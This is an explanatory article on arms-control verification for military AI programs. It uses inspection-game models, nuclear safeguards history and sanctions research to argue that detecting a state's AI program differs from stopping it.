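# Does Revealing a Military AI Program Have the Same Effect as Stopping It?

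## What is the difference between revealing a military AI program and stopping it?

A military AI program is a state's organised effort to build or field artificial intelligence for its armed forces or intelligence services. Such programs range from the software in a single type of drone to large models that a government trains for planning or hacking. Satellites, inspectors, informants and company records can help other states learn about these programs, but they are much less help in ending the ones those states want stopped. Discovery by itself removes only a program's secrecy. Whether the program then ends depends on what other governments do with the knowledge and on what the state running it manages to keep.

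### What a program consists of

The United States has publicly described its own program. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued a strategy memorandum under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to the department's summary, *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, seven projects will carry out the strategy, including AI-powered swarms, software agents for managing battles and generative models for staff. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption* reports that these efforts should support a workforce of more than three million people, and mentions new computing infrastructure, wider access to data and a drive to recruit AI specialists.

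A military AI program consists of people who write and test software, data to train it on, specialised chips, data centres to house the chips, trained models, and the systems that soldiers or intelligence officers use. The processing power that the chips supply is called compute. A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone who holds the file can copy. A state can lose some of these parts and keep others. Chips wear out, and a state under sanctions has trouble replacing them, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the engineers remember how they trained the model.

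Few parts of a military AI program are military by nature. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine and note that private industry and research organisations develop most of it. AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that bans on particular applications might hold if states were clear about what they had banned and could check each other's compliance.

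The targeting software in a drone is a relatively small program. Developers train a modest image-recognition model on pictures of vehicles and launchers, then load it onto a chip in the aircraft. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a larger system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to detect objects in real time. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' statement that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widely used. An outsider can photograph a drone but cannot see whether its software only suggests targets or also attacks them, and an update could switch it from one to the other overnight.

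To make a large model for cyber operations, a state or its contractor would train a general model on vast amounts of text and code, using thousands of advanced chips, and then train it further to find and exploit software flaws. (US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that attackers already use Chinese AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).) The training is harder to conceal than the finished model, which fits on a few storage drives. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a cluster of this size as an industrial installation that consumes power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work, so a picture of the building does little to show whether a military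 model is being trained there.

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military AI. The general laws of war apply to it, but governments dispute whether those laws are enough. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the result will be binding. The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which is so far a statement of principle.

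### From seeing a program to ending it

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, through satellites, sensors, inspectors, records or informants. Verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. Monitoring leaves that judgement unsettled more often than one might expect. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

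Detection happens when monitoring gives good reason to believe that a prohibited activity is under way. Exposure means telling the violator, other governments or the public what has been detected, which a government may choose not to do in order to protect its sources. Enforcement is whatever others do to penalise or end a violation. Denial means making the activity impossible or much harder by withholding inputs, disabling equipment or destroying facilities. It need not wait for detection, since a government can refuse to sell a rival advanced chips without evidence of any particular program.

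First, someone sees an activity, attributes it to a state, judges it a violation and responds to it. Finally, the state ends the activity or loses the means to continue it. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* similarly separates detecting violations, identifying them and assuring consequences, and it criticizes officials and campaigners because they tend to lose focus once they have an agreement to implement.

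An invented case shows how attempts to reveal and stop a program can fail at each step. Two rivals, Arden and Belmar, belong to a treaty that forbids members to train AI models for attacks on power grids, and Arden's army decides to train one anyway. Belmar may never detect the project, because the army rents chips in commercial data centres in three countries and has no new building to photograph. If Belmar does notice an odd training run, the contracts name a logistics firm as the customer, and nobody can show who is behind it. If Belmar then obtains the invoices, Arden admits that its army is paying but says that the model looks for weaknesses in Arden's own grid so that engineers can repair them, which the treaty allows. Even if a leaked order disproves this, the country that supplies Arden's chips does not want to lose a customer and only signs a statement of concern. If the supplier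 does cut off the chips and Arden closes the project in front of inspectors, an army officer may still have a copy of the model's weights.

Daley distinguishes the first two failures in much the same way, treating a clandestine cluster as a problem of detection and a run spread over several firms or jurisdictions as one of accounting and attribution. Arden's excuse about repairs exploits what Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call distinguishability, that is, how easily military uses of a technology can be told from civilian ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more monitoring states need to detect a violation. Missile silos are easy to recognise, but a fermenter, an example Daley borrows from their work, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

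Whether a program breaks a rule also depends on how the rule is worded. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that controls can apply to the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. If the treaty had banned only attacks on power grids, Arden's training run would not have violated it. No rule yet covers most military AI, so other governments can judge a program only by how much they fear it.

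A developer can copy a trained AI model and keep it in a safe, so a monitoring system that catches a forbidden run only after that provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Programs with bulkier products have also survived discovery. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency with exposing North Korea's violations and giving a global response its legitimacy, though the treaty alone could not prevent North Korea from leaving and building the bomb. They mean this as a defence of the treaty, and it is a fair one. A monitoring system does its job when it reveals a violation, even if nobody acts on it, but a government can't rely on detection alone to stop a program.

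### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé made this argument in the early years of arms control. His RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), held that the risk of detection will probably not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The better-known version, *After Detection—What?*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Debate at the time centred on how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Iklé replied that "what counts are the political and military consequences of a violation", since these alone determine whether the violator gains overall. Even near-certain detection would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

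Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, points out that Iklé tried to answer the question, which people tend to remember as rhetorical, by going through the possible reactions. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might let them lapse in favour of policies it cared about more. World opinion would count for little because "memory is so short". International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. None of this was likely to work without military measures, whether restorative or punitive, and the injured country had to show beforehand that it would accept higher defence spending and a sharper arms race. Iklé called the package "a program to deter evasion" and was pessimistic about its chances.

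Roberts counts nine changes in the forty years that followed. Several made it easier to respond to a violation. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many treaties had gained standing bodies to handle complaints, and governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. Other changes made responding harder. Treaties now covered chemistry and biology, where defensive work is legal and some of the banned activity might take place in private plants. They also had many members that a given violation did not threaten. Middle Eastern governments, for instance, took little interest in North Korea's violations. Allies trusted American evidence less after the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons but failed to persuade those allies. It had also become harder to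 match a violation in kind, as the United States was not going to rebuild a biological arsenal in response to Russia keeping one.

Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem "hardly at all". He found few cases of restored compliance except where the regime had changed, as in Russia. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* later offered an answer to Iklé based on four historical cases: the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea.

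Roberts treated Iraq, one of his two main examples, as a violator that the world had failed to disarm, but search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons there after the 2003 invasion. Outsiders can therefore also make the opposite mistake and keep punishing a country for a program that has mostly ended. Roberts thought concerted action was possible mainly because the worst violators were isolated "rogue states" and not peers of the great powers. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because the leading developers of AI weapons include the United States and Russia. Both opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in November, Jurist reports, and both can veto any action by the UN Security Council.

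### What can change after a discovery

A discovery can have three independent effects, so asking only whether it worked is too coarse. It can change the conduct of the monitored state, which may stop, slow down or carry on. It can change the state's capability, meaning what it could do next month if it chose. It can also change what rivals do, since a government that learns of a program may build its own, and one that finds its fears unfounded may relax. Chayes, in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, assigns verification two similar tasks, to deter the would-be violator and to reassure the state that complies. Capability needs to be assessed separately. Closing its project completely changed Arden's conduct but hardly changed its capability. An air strike on a data centre might leave a government with fewer chips but make it more determined to continue.

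Conduct needs dividing further, because a state that appears to have stopped may have done any of four things.

| Response | What the state does | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Halts the work but stays ready to resume | Staff, chips, data and weights |
| Hiding | Carries on with fewer visible signs | Nearly everything, at some cost in speed |
| Relocating | Moves the work to another site, firm or country | Most of it, after a delay |
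| Abandoning | Breaks up the team, gives up or converts the equipment, deletes the weights | What the engineers remember |

All four can look the same from above at first, with less activity at the data centre and an empty car park. Exposure can itself push a state towards hiding or relocating its program, because the state can learn from a detailed accusation which signs gave the program away. Abandonment is the hardest of the four to confirm, because inspectors can count chips and interview staff but cannot prove that no copy of a file survives.

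## Why would being seen deter a state?

In the invented case of the power-grid model, Belmar ran into trouble at every step after Arden began its project, and would have had none if Arden had decided not to begin. Much of arms control relies on deterrence by detection, the idea that a state will refrain from a violation because it expects others to catch it. Whether this works depends on how likely detection is and on what the state thinks it would gain, lose and keep.

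Game theorists model this choice as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and an inspector checks whether it has. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first such studies to about 1961, the year of Iklé's article. The researchers, like Iklé, had a nuclear test ban in mind.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that train ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus replies that fines are a poor measure of the inspectors' value. A single inspector would collect many fines because many passengers would ride without paying, while enough inspectors to check everyone would collect none. The inspectors' value depends on how passengers weigh the fare against the risk of a fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, a passenger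 who expects to be checked on one trip in twenty would spend the same on average with or without buying tickets. If the passenger expects more frequent checks, buying tickets is cheaper.

### The inspection game

For arms control, Avenhaus sets a state's payoff for complying at zero. A state that violates the agreement gains d if nobody notices and loses b if the inspectors catch it. The inspectors lose in both cases, but less if they catch the violation, so they do best when the state complies.

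Let p be the probability that the inspectors detect a violation. On average, violating brings the state (1 − p)d − pb. This is less than zero, and complying is therefore better, only if

p > d / (b + d)

If a secret violation is worth 10 to a state and the penalty for being caught is 30, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 10/40, or 0.25, to deter it. Inspectors who would catch one violation in three are therefore good enough. If the penalty is only 5, p must exceed 10/15, or about 0.67, and the same inspectors are not good enough. With no penalty, p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Even a state certain to be caught would gain nothing by complying, since it would end up with zero either way.

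Nobody can measure these values, and the violator's decision depends on its own estimates of them. A government that underrates the inspectors, or thinks its rivals too timid to punish it, may cheat even when an outsider could show that it should expect to lose by cheating. Avenhaus also notes that arms control officials complain about models in which a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that a state has reason to comply without working out what it would get by cheating.

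Inspectors also sometimes accuse states that have done nothing wrong. These false alarms weaken deterrence by making honesty less attractive, since an honest state can be punished for a violation it did not commit and end up with less than zero. To compensate, inspectors have to catch more of the real violations.

False alarms also give the inspectors a reason not to inspect. If a state always complied, every alarm would be false and would harm the inspectors too, so they would do better to stop inspecting. But then the state would do better to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the state therefore cheats some of the time. He finds, to his own surprise, that the inspectors can prevent this if they always inspect and credibly announce how readily they will raise the alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more violations but causes more false accusations, and at the right sensitivity the state complies.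 *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this arrangement leadership, because the inspector moves first and commits to a strategy.

Because AI is dual-use, false alarms are likely to be common. Inspectors who treated every large training run as suspicious would mostly flag ordinary commercial work.

### What the violator keeps

In Avenhaus's game, a violator that the inspectors catch loses b and keeps nothing from the violation. Arden could keep a great deal, because an army officer might still have a copy of the weights after the project closed. The following extension, added here and not taken from Avenhaus's paper, covers that possibility.

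Let g be the benefit that the violator still has after detection. An undetected model for attacking power grids is worth 10 to Arden. If Belmar learns of the model, it will repair some of the flaws that the model exploits but not all of them, so the model is still worth 8. Arden's payoff after detection is now g − b, and it will comply only if

p > d / (d + b − g)

Since p cannot be greater than 1, this is possible only if b is greater than g, that is, if the penalty outweighs what Arden keeps. With a penalty of 5, the formula gives 10/7, or about 1.43, so no detection rate will deter Arden, even with better satellites. If Belmar were certain to catch it, Arden would still come out 3 ahead.

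If other states could stop the program completely, g would fall to 0 and the threshold would return to 0.67, so better monitoring could again make the difference. If they managed it only half the time, g would average 4 and the threshold would be 0.91. (For some weapons g may even be larger than d, because a weapon meant to frighten a rival works only when the rival knows about it. A state with such a weapon wants others to find it eventually.)

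A detected violation may also go unpunished. If r is the chance that a penalty follows detection, rb replaces b in the formula. The table uses this revised formula for several cases in which an undetected violation is worth 10.

| What the state expects after detection | Penalty (b) | Chance of penalty (r) | Benefit kept (g) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty, program stopped | 5 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.67 |
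| Light penalty, program mostly survives | 5 | 1 | 8 | No rate is enough |
| Heavy penalty, program mostly survives | 30 | 1 | 8 | Above 0.31 |
| Heavy penalty half the time, program mostly survives | 30 | 0.5 | 8 | Above 0.59 |
| Heavy penalty a quarter of the time, program mostly survives | 30 | 0.25 | 8 | No rate is enough |

In the last row, the penalty averages only 7.5, slightly less than what the state keeps. A penalty of 10 imposed every time would deter the state better than a penalty of 30 imposed one time in four, although inspectors would still have to catch more than 83 per cent of violations.

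### Restoring the balance and punishing the violator

Iklé's distinction between restorative and punitive military measures fits this model well. As Roberts recounts, restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. After a secret nuclear test, for example, the injured country might resume testing and catch up. Iklé doubted that this prospect would deter anyone, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". It would come out ahead unless the violation was noticed, in which case it would be no worse off than before. In the model, this is the case where b and g are both zero.

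Punitive measures are meant to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought that a violation should settle any doubts about the violator's intentions, and that the injured countries should then give up negotiated restraint and arm against it. A government that foresaw this would have to weigh the short-term gain from cheating against a lasting military decline.

Stopping a program mostly restores the earlier situation. If Belmar could shut down Arden's project and destroy every copy of the weights, Arden would be back where it started and might reasonably try again. Arden would also have lost the money and time it had spent, which is a kind of penalty. That loss could be large for a program that needed thousands of advanced chips, but it would be trivial for one that adapted a small targeting model. A government that also wants to deter the next program therefore needs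 some further penalty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency took a similar view of its own inspections, which check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lists deterrence "by the risk of early detection" among the purposes of inspection. But in a booklet on the aims and limits of these inspections, the IAEA (1983) wrote that detection by itself "might not represent a meaningful risk" to a state that did not expect effective sanctions.

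The agency could do little to impose those sanctions. Its board could tell a state to correct the violation, report it to the UN Security Council, cut off technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights. The booklet predicted that the violator would at least suffer some public humiliation. It noted that collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 had not been very effective, and that the reactions of individual governments would probably matter more. But those governments were "very reluctant to specify in advance" what they would do. An inspector can announce an inspection plan, as in Avenhaus's leadership game, but a state thinking about cheating has to guess how large the penalty would be and how likely it is. That uncertainty may deter a cautious government, but a bold one can assume that its rivals will do nothing.

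The booklet also set a modest goal for deterrence. The risk of detection should be high enough that a state determined to build a bomb would choose some path other than secretly diverting material from inspected plants. It might, for instance, withdraw from the treaty at three months' notice or build separate plants unknown to the inspectors. The IAEA thought that open withdrawal would at least attract attention and possibly severe penalties. Good inspections can thus deter a state from one route to the weapon without deterring it from seeking the weapon. The same could happen with AI, because a government that knows inspectors are counting the chips in its own data centres can rent chips abroad.

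### Can publicity be the penalty?

General David Berger, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, proposed relying more on exposure because he thought threats of punishment had failed. According to Breaking Defense's *US Should Pursue ‘Deterrence By Detection,’ Says Marine Corps Commandant* (2021), Berger was worried about "gray zone" activity, meaning aggression below the level of armed conflict. Chinese coast guard and militia vessels were driving off fishing boats in disputed waters, and sending three aircraft carriers would not stop them because the United States could not reasonably open fire over a fishing boat. Berger wanted to convince China that the United States would see everything it did and "shine a big light" on it.

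Berger did not treat exposure as a complete substitute for force. The Washington Times (2021) describes a journal article in which he paired deterrence by detection with "highly lethal" strike forces. In February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and with Russian troops massing nearby, he said that no single form of deterrence would be enough (Breaking Defense, *Berger calls for ‘deterrence by detection’ in light of Russia-Ukraine tensions*, 2022). He also thought it was too early to use the crisis as a case study.

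In a 2023 essay reprinted in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), David Trachtenberg of the National Institute for Public Policy calls deterrence by detection "a mirage" and cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Before the invasion, the United States released satellite photographs and an unusual amount of declassified intelligence about the Russian build-up. News organisations published likely invasion routes and an estimate that as many as 50,000 civilians might be killed or wounded, and reported that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border. None of this stopped President Putin from invading. Trachtenberg's other examples include the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and Russia's 9M729 missile, two exposed treaty violations that had very different outcomes.

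His account of Ukraine shows that deterrence can fail even when detection succeeds. Washington had seen the preparations and told the world about them, so p was close to 1. But Putin said publicly that he expected sanctions, and he evidently thought Ukraine was worth them. Trachtenberg adds that Western leaders had made the decision easier by announcing what they would not do, such as sending American troops to fight.

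However, the case is as much evidence against threats of punishment as against publicity. The Biden administration had warned of severe economic sanctions but held them in reserve. Its spokesman argued that a state punished in advance "might as well just go ahead and do it". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked what use sanctions would be after the bombardment. Trachtenberg sides with the critics who wanted a tougher approach, but accepts that threats of punishment do not always work either.

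It is also unclear how far American officials expected the disclosures to prevent the war. Trachtenberg says they reportedly did expect this, but the official he quotes in support was talking about stopping Russia from controlling the story with disinformation. Others wanted to unite the allies behind a tougher response, and officials later said the disclosures had forced Russia to change its tactics. Trachtenberg grants that sharing intelligence helped NATO stay together after the invasion. The disclosures served those aims better than they worked as a deterrent, though they also risked revealing how the United States had obtained the information.

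The evidence that being seen deters a state is thin. Trachtenberg discusses an article by the retired general Frank McKenzie and Bilal Saab, who argue that letting Iran know it is being watched may be the cheapest way to deter its smaller attacks. In November 2022 the United States publicised intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. The publicity may have deterred Iran, or Iran may never have decided to attack. McKenzie and Saab acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to work, especially against an opponent preparing for conventional war.

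Berger and Trachtenberg are partly discussing different kinds of aggression. China gains little by driving off a fishing boat, and part of the attraction is that few people notice, so even moderate embarrassment might deter it. An aggressor that conquers a country gains something it can keep even while everyone watches. Embarrassment alone seems unlikely to stop most military AI programs. The United States announces its own program in press releases, so a rival can hardly shame it by revealing that the program exists. Publicity might have more effect on a government that had promised not to train a particular model and wanted others to keep trusting its promises.

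### The violators who never appear

A list of exposed violators leaves out every government that considered breaking the rules and decided against it. Suppose twenty governments consider a forbidden weapons program, and the threat of sanctions deters fifteen of them. Other countries catch and sanction the five that go ahead, and one of those gives up its program. The threat and the sanctions together kept sixteen of the twenty from getting the weapon, but someone who studied only the sanctioned governments would conclude that sanctions work one time in five.

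Researchers call this a selection effect, because governments end up on the list by being unusually determined or unusually hard to punish. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that it has hidden much of the effect of American policy on nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs.

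A change in American policy made the study possible. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. If the threat worked, it should have deterred mainly governments that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection, and mainly after the change. This comparison is better than counting every government without a nuclear program as a success, since most of them never wanted one.

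Miller found, as he expected, that after the late 1970s countries that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that only insulated, inward-looking regimes did so. Sanctions rarely stopped those regimes' programs. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

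The model helps explain both results. The new laws raised r, the chance that a penalty would follow, and a country's dependence on the United States raised b. Miller's study does not measure p separately, so it is stronger evidence that governments respond to expected penalties than that they respond to better monitoring.

Miller later expanded the argument into a book, which *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses. By the book's count, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a program was under way. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging sanctions by these cases alone to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who never speed.

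The reviewers mostly accept that sanctions deterred some governments but question how much of the decline they explain. Julia Macdonald points out that supplier countries began restricting nuclear exports in the same years, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Fuhrmann wonders whether the comparison before and after 1976 also reflects the influence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller's results were similar when he accounted for treaty membership. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. He also doubts Miller's claim that rewards are less effective than sanctions, since a believable and generous offer should change a government's calculation in much the same way as a threat.

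The selection effect matters for any history of states caught violating a rule. Most of those states had already considered the risk and accepted it, so they should be harder to move than the average government. States that miscalculated should be the exceptions. In her review, Macdonald found the archival evidence on Taiwan persuasive. In a dissertation that also covers Pakistan, Miller (2014) concludes that a credible threat can halt an existing program if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan had both started their programs before the American laws changed. Fuhrmann adds Iraq and, at least temporarily, Iran, which both faced sanctions from a broader group of countries than they had probably expected.

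A government in that position also needs to believe the penalty will end if it gives up the program. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief once the two sides reach a deal, perhaps with government export credits. He also suggests that the United States should sometimes lift sanctions it imposed over other disputes, so that the country has more to gain by restraining its nuclear work.

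## How early must a program be found for anyone to act?

Real inspectors can do something the inspection game leaves out, which is to catch a violation too late, when the state already has what it wanted and other governments can punish it but no longer stop it. The IAEA's standard agreement therefore calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Inspectors need numbers for both terms to plan their visits, and an advisory group of technical experts supplied provisional ones in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

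### How much material, and how fast

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is only about 0.7 per cent in the natural metal and must be raised in an enrichment plant to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where the share is at least 20 per cent, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

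The experts also estimated the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. They assumed that the state already had the necessary workshops, had practised on dummy parts and had built and tested everything in the bomb except the nuclear material. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly. The table compares the values in the 1983 IAEA booklet with those in the current *IAEA Safeguards Glossary*, published in 2022.

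| Starting material | 1983 booklet | 2022 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unused compounds and mixtures | Not listed | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | About a year | 3–12 months |

The significant quantities for plutonium and uranium are the same in both, and the conversion times have barely changed. The main difference is that, under the glossary's estimates, a state could turn low-enriched uranium into bomb parts in as little as three months.

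Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepts the shortest conversion time. He calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because skilled designers could make a small bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium. If he is right, inspectors need to detect much smaller losses.

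### When counting takes longer than building

The IAEA decided that inspectors should detect a diversion within about the conversion time, or at most three times that long. This was difficult in plants that handle plutonium or uranium as powders, liquids and gases. To take a full inventory, the operator has to stop production, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the material into a form that inspectors can measure accurately. This often takes longer than the seven to ten days a state would need to make the bomb parts. The IAEA concluded that a plant could shut down for an inventory at most four times a year, and that most operators would resist more than one or two shutdowns.

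Suppose a well-prepared state removes 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after a quarterly inventory. It could have the parts of a bomb ten days later. The next inventory would correctly show the loss, but only about 80 days after that, too late to warn anyone.

The agency tried to fill the gap with cameras, seals, partial inventories and, at some larger plants, inspectors stationed there continuously. It was also studying "near-real-time" accountancy, which uses a plant's own instruments to take very frequent partial inventories. It doubted that a state would remove so much material at once, since the next inventory would expose the theft and the state could instead withdraw legally from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a state removed a little at a time, it would take longer to collect a significant quantity, so inspectors would have more time to detect the removal.

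But measurement error can hide small thefts. Cochran considers a pilot reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so 800 kg of plutonium passes through each year. A measurement error of 0.5 to 1 per cent is 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity a year. At a commercial plant ten times the size, a state could take that much in about a month.

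For these reasons, Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* (2014), urged the agency to admit that it cannot safeguard enrichment and reprocessing plants, in the sense of detecting a diversion early enough for outsiders to prevent a bomb. They argue that the agency can only learn of a diversion at these plants afterwards. A Harvard Belfer Center paper that is much more sympathetic to the IAEA agrees that timely detection of diverted plutonium or centrifuge-enriched uranium will always be "very difficult, if not impossible".

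Cochran goes further and would ban plants that handle unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons, rather than rely on detecting a diversion. By 2005 the IAEA's goal was to detect a diversion of these materials within a month. He points out that a state could turn them into bomb parts in less time, and that a month is also too short for diplomacy. The state would have its bomb parts before the agency's staff could finish a report to the board, let alone before the board could report to the UN Security Council.

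The critics seem right about a state that has everything else ready, but most states do not. If a government still has to design and test the rest of its bomb, others have more time to act. The Belfer Center paper also notes that North Korea is the only violator of the treaty to have acquired nuclear weapons, and attributes that to something other than a failure of inspections.

### Counting back from the finish

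Cochran's complaint about diplomacy applies to any weapons program. Warning time is the time between detection and the moment when the violator has the capability it wants. Other governments use up some of it before they can do anything, so what matters is the usable margin:

usable margin = warning time − (time to confirm + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose Arden begins a 90-day training run for its power-grid model and Belmar finds it on day 30. The warning time is 60 days. Belmar takes 20 days to confirm what the run is for, and it and its allies take another 30 to decide on a response. They have 10 days left to act. If the country that supplies Arden's chips can get them switched off in four days, the usable margin is six days. If it needs 14 days, Arden finishes the run four days before the chips are switched off.

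The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Days left in which to act |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Belmar finds the run on day 45 | None; the decision comes 5 days late |
| Confirmation takes 40 days | None; the decision comes 10 days late |
| The decision takes 10 days | 30 |
| Arden uses half as many chips again and finishes in 60 days | None; the decision comes 20 days late |

Thirty days is optimistic for a decision by several governments. According to the Belfer Center paper, the IAEA's board took more than three years after the facts were clear to find Iran in violation over its enrichment program. Better sensors would not have shortened that delay. Governments can save time by agreeing beforehand on how they will respond, but they can't safely skip confirmation, because large training runs usually have innocent purposes.

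Counting back from the end of a run also gives a deadline for detecting it. If the whole response takes 60 days, Belmar has to find a 90-day run by day 30. For a state with plutonium metal and a ten-day conversion time, a 60-day response would have to begin 50 days before the state took the material.

### After the last day of training

In the inspection game, g, the benefit that the violator keeps after detection, jumps when training ends, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. If Belmar gets the chips switched off on day 89, Arden has an incomplete model. By day 91, Arden may have copies of the weights in three countries, and switching off the chips would only hinder its next project. By contrast, a country that has finished a bomb core still has to put it into a weapon, other countries might seize or destroy it, and a second core requires another few kilograms of plutonium.

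This jump is why Daley calls late detection "information, not a warning". To get a warning, he wants chips that report on their use during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs. He also wants penalties that start with extra inspections or a loss of market access.

Even day 89 may be too late to act. Developers routinely save the weights during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. An army that loses its chips on day 80 may still have a saved copy that is already useful, or may finish the training on other chips.

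### Which clocks are long enough?

The nuclear experts gave each material its own conversion time. For AI, the equivalent time would depend on what the state starts with and how powerful a model it wants.

A state that trains a leading model from scratch gives others the most time to act. A few years ago, the longest runs typically took ninety days, according to a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* citing Meta's Llama 3. The research group Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at about nine months, probably around 2027, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. If Belmar found a nine-month run on day 30, it would have about 240 days of warning, far more than an inspector gets with plutonium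 metal. A state that feared discovery could shorten the run by using more chips, but that would make the installation larger.

Warning signs might also appear before the final training run begins. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 per cent in roughly comparable periods. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. A military program that had to do similar groundwork would use its chips heavily for months before the final run. A program that copied the leading companies' methods could skip part of this work, though Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

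When a program adapts an existing model, others have very little time to act. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose pre-training, the long first stage of learning from general text, took about 235,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. The final stages, which shape how the model responds, took about 4,000 GPU-hours, which is less than three days on the 64 chips that the developers used for an intermediate stage. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports only 763 GPU-hours for its last round of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That is about 12 hours on 64 chips. The 763 GPU-hours exclude failed attempts and experiments, and a capable hacking model would probably need much more. Still, if Arden downloaded a strong general model and trained it for a week to attack power grids, Belmar would act far too late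 even if it noticed on the first day, because it needs 50 days to confirm and decide.

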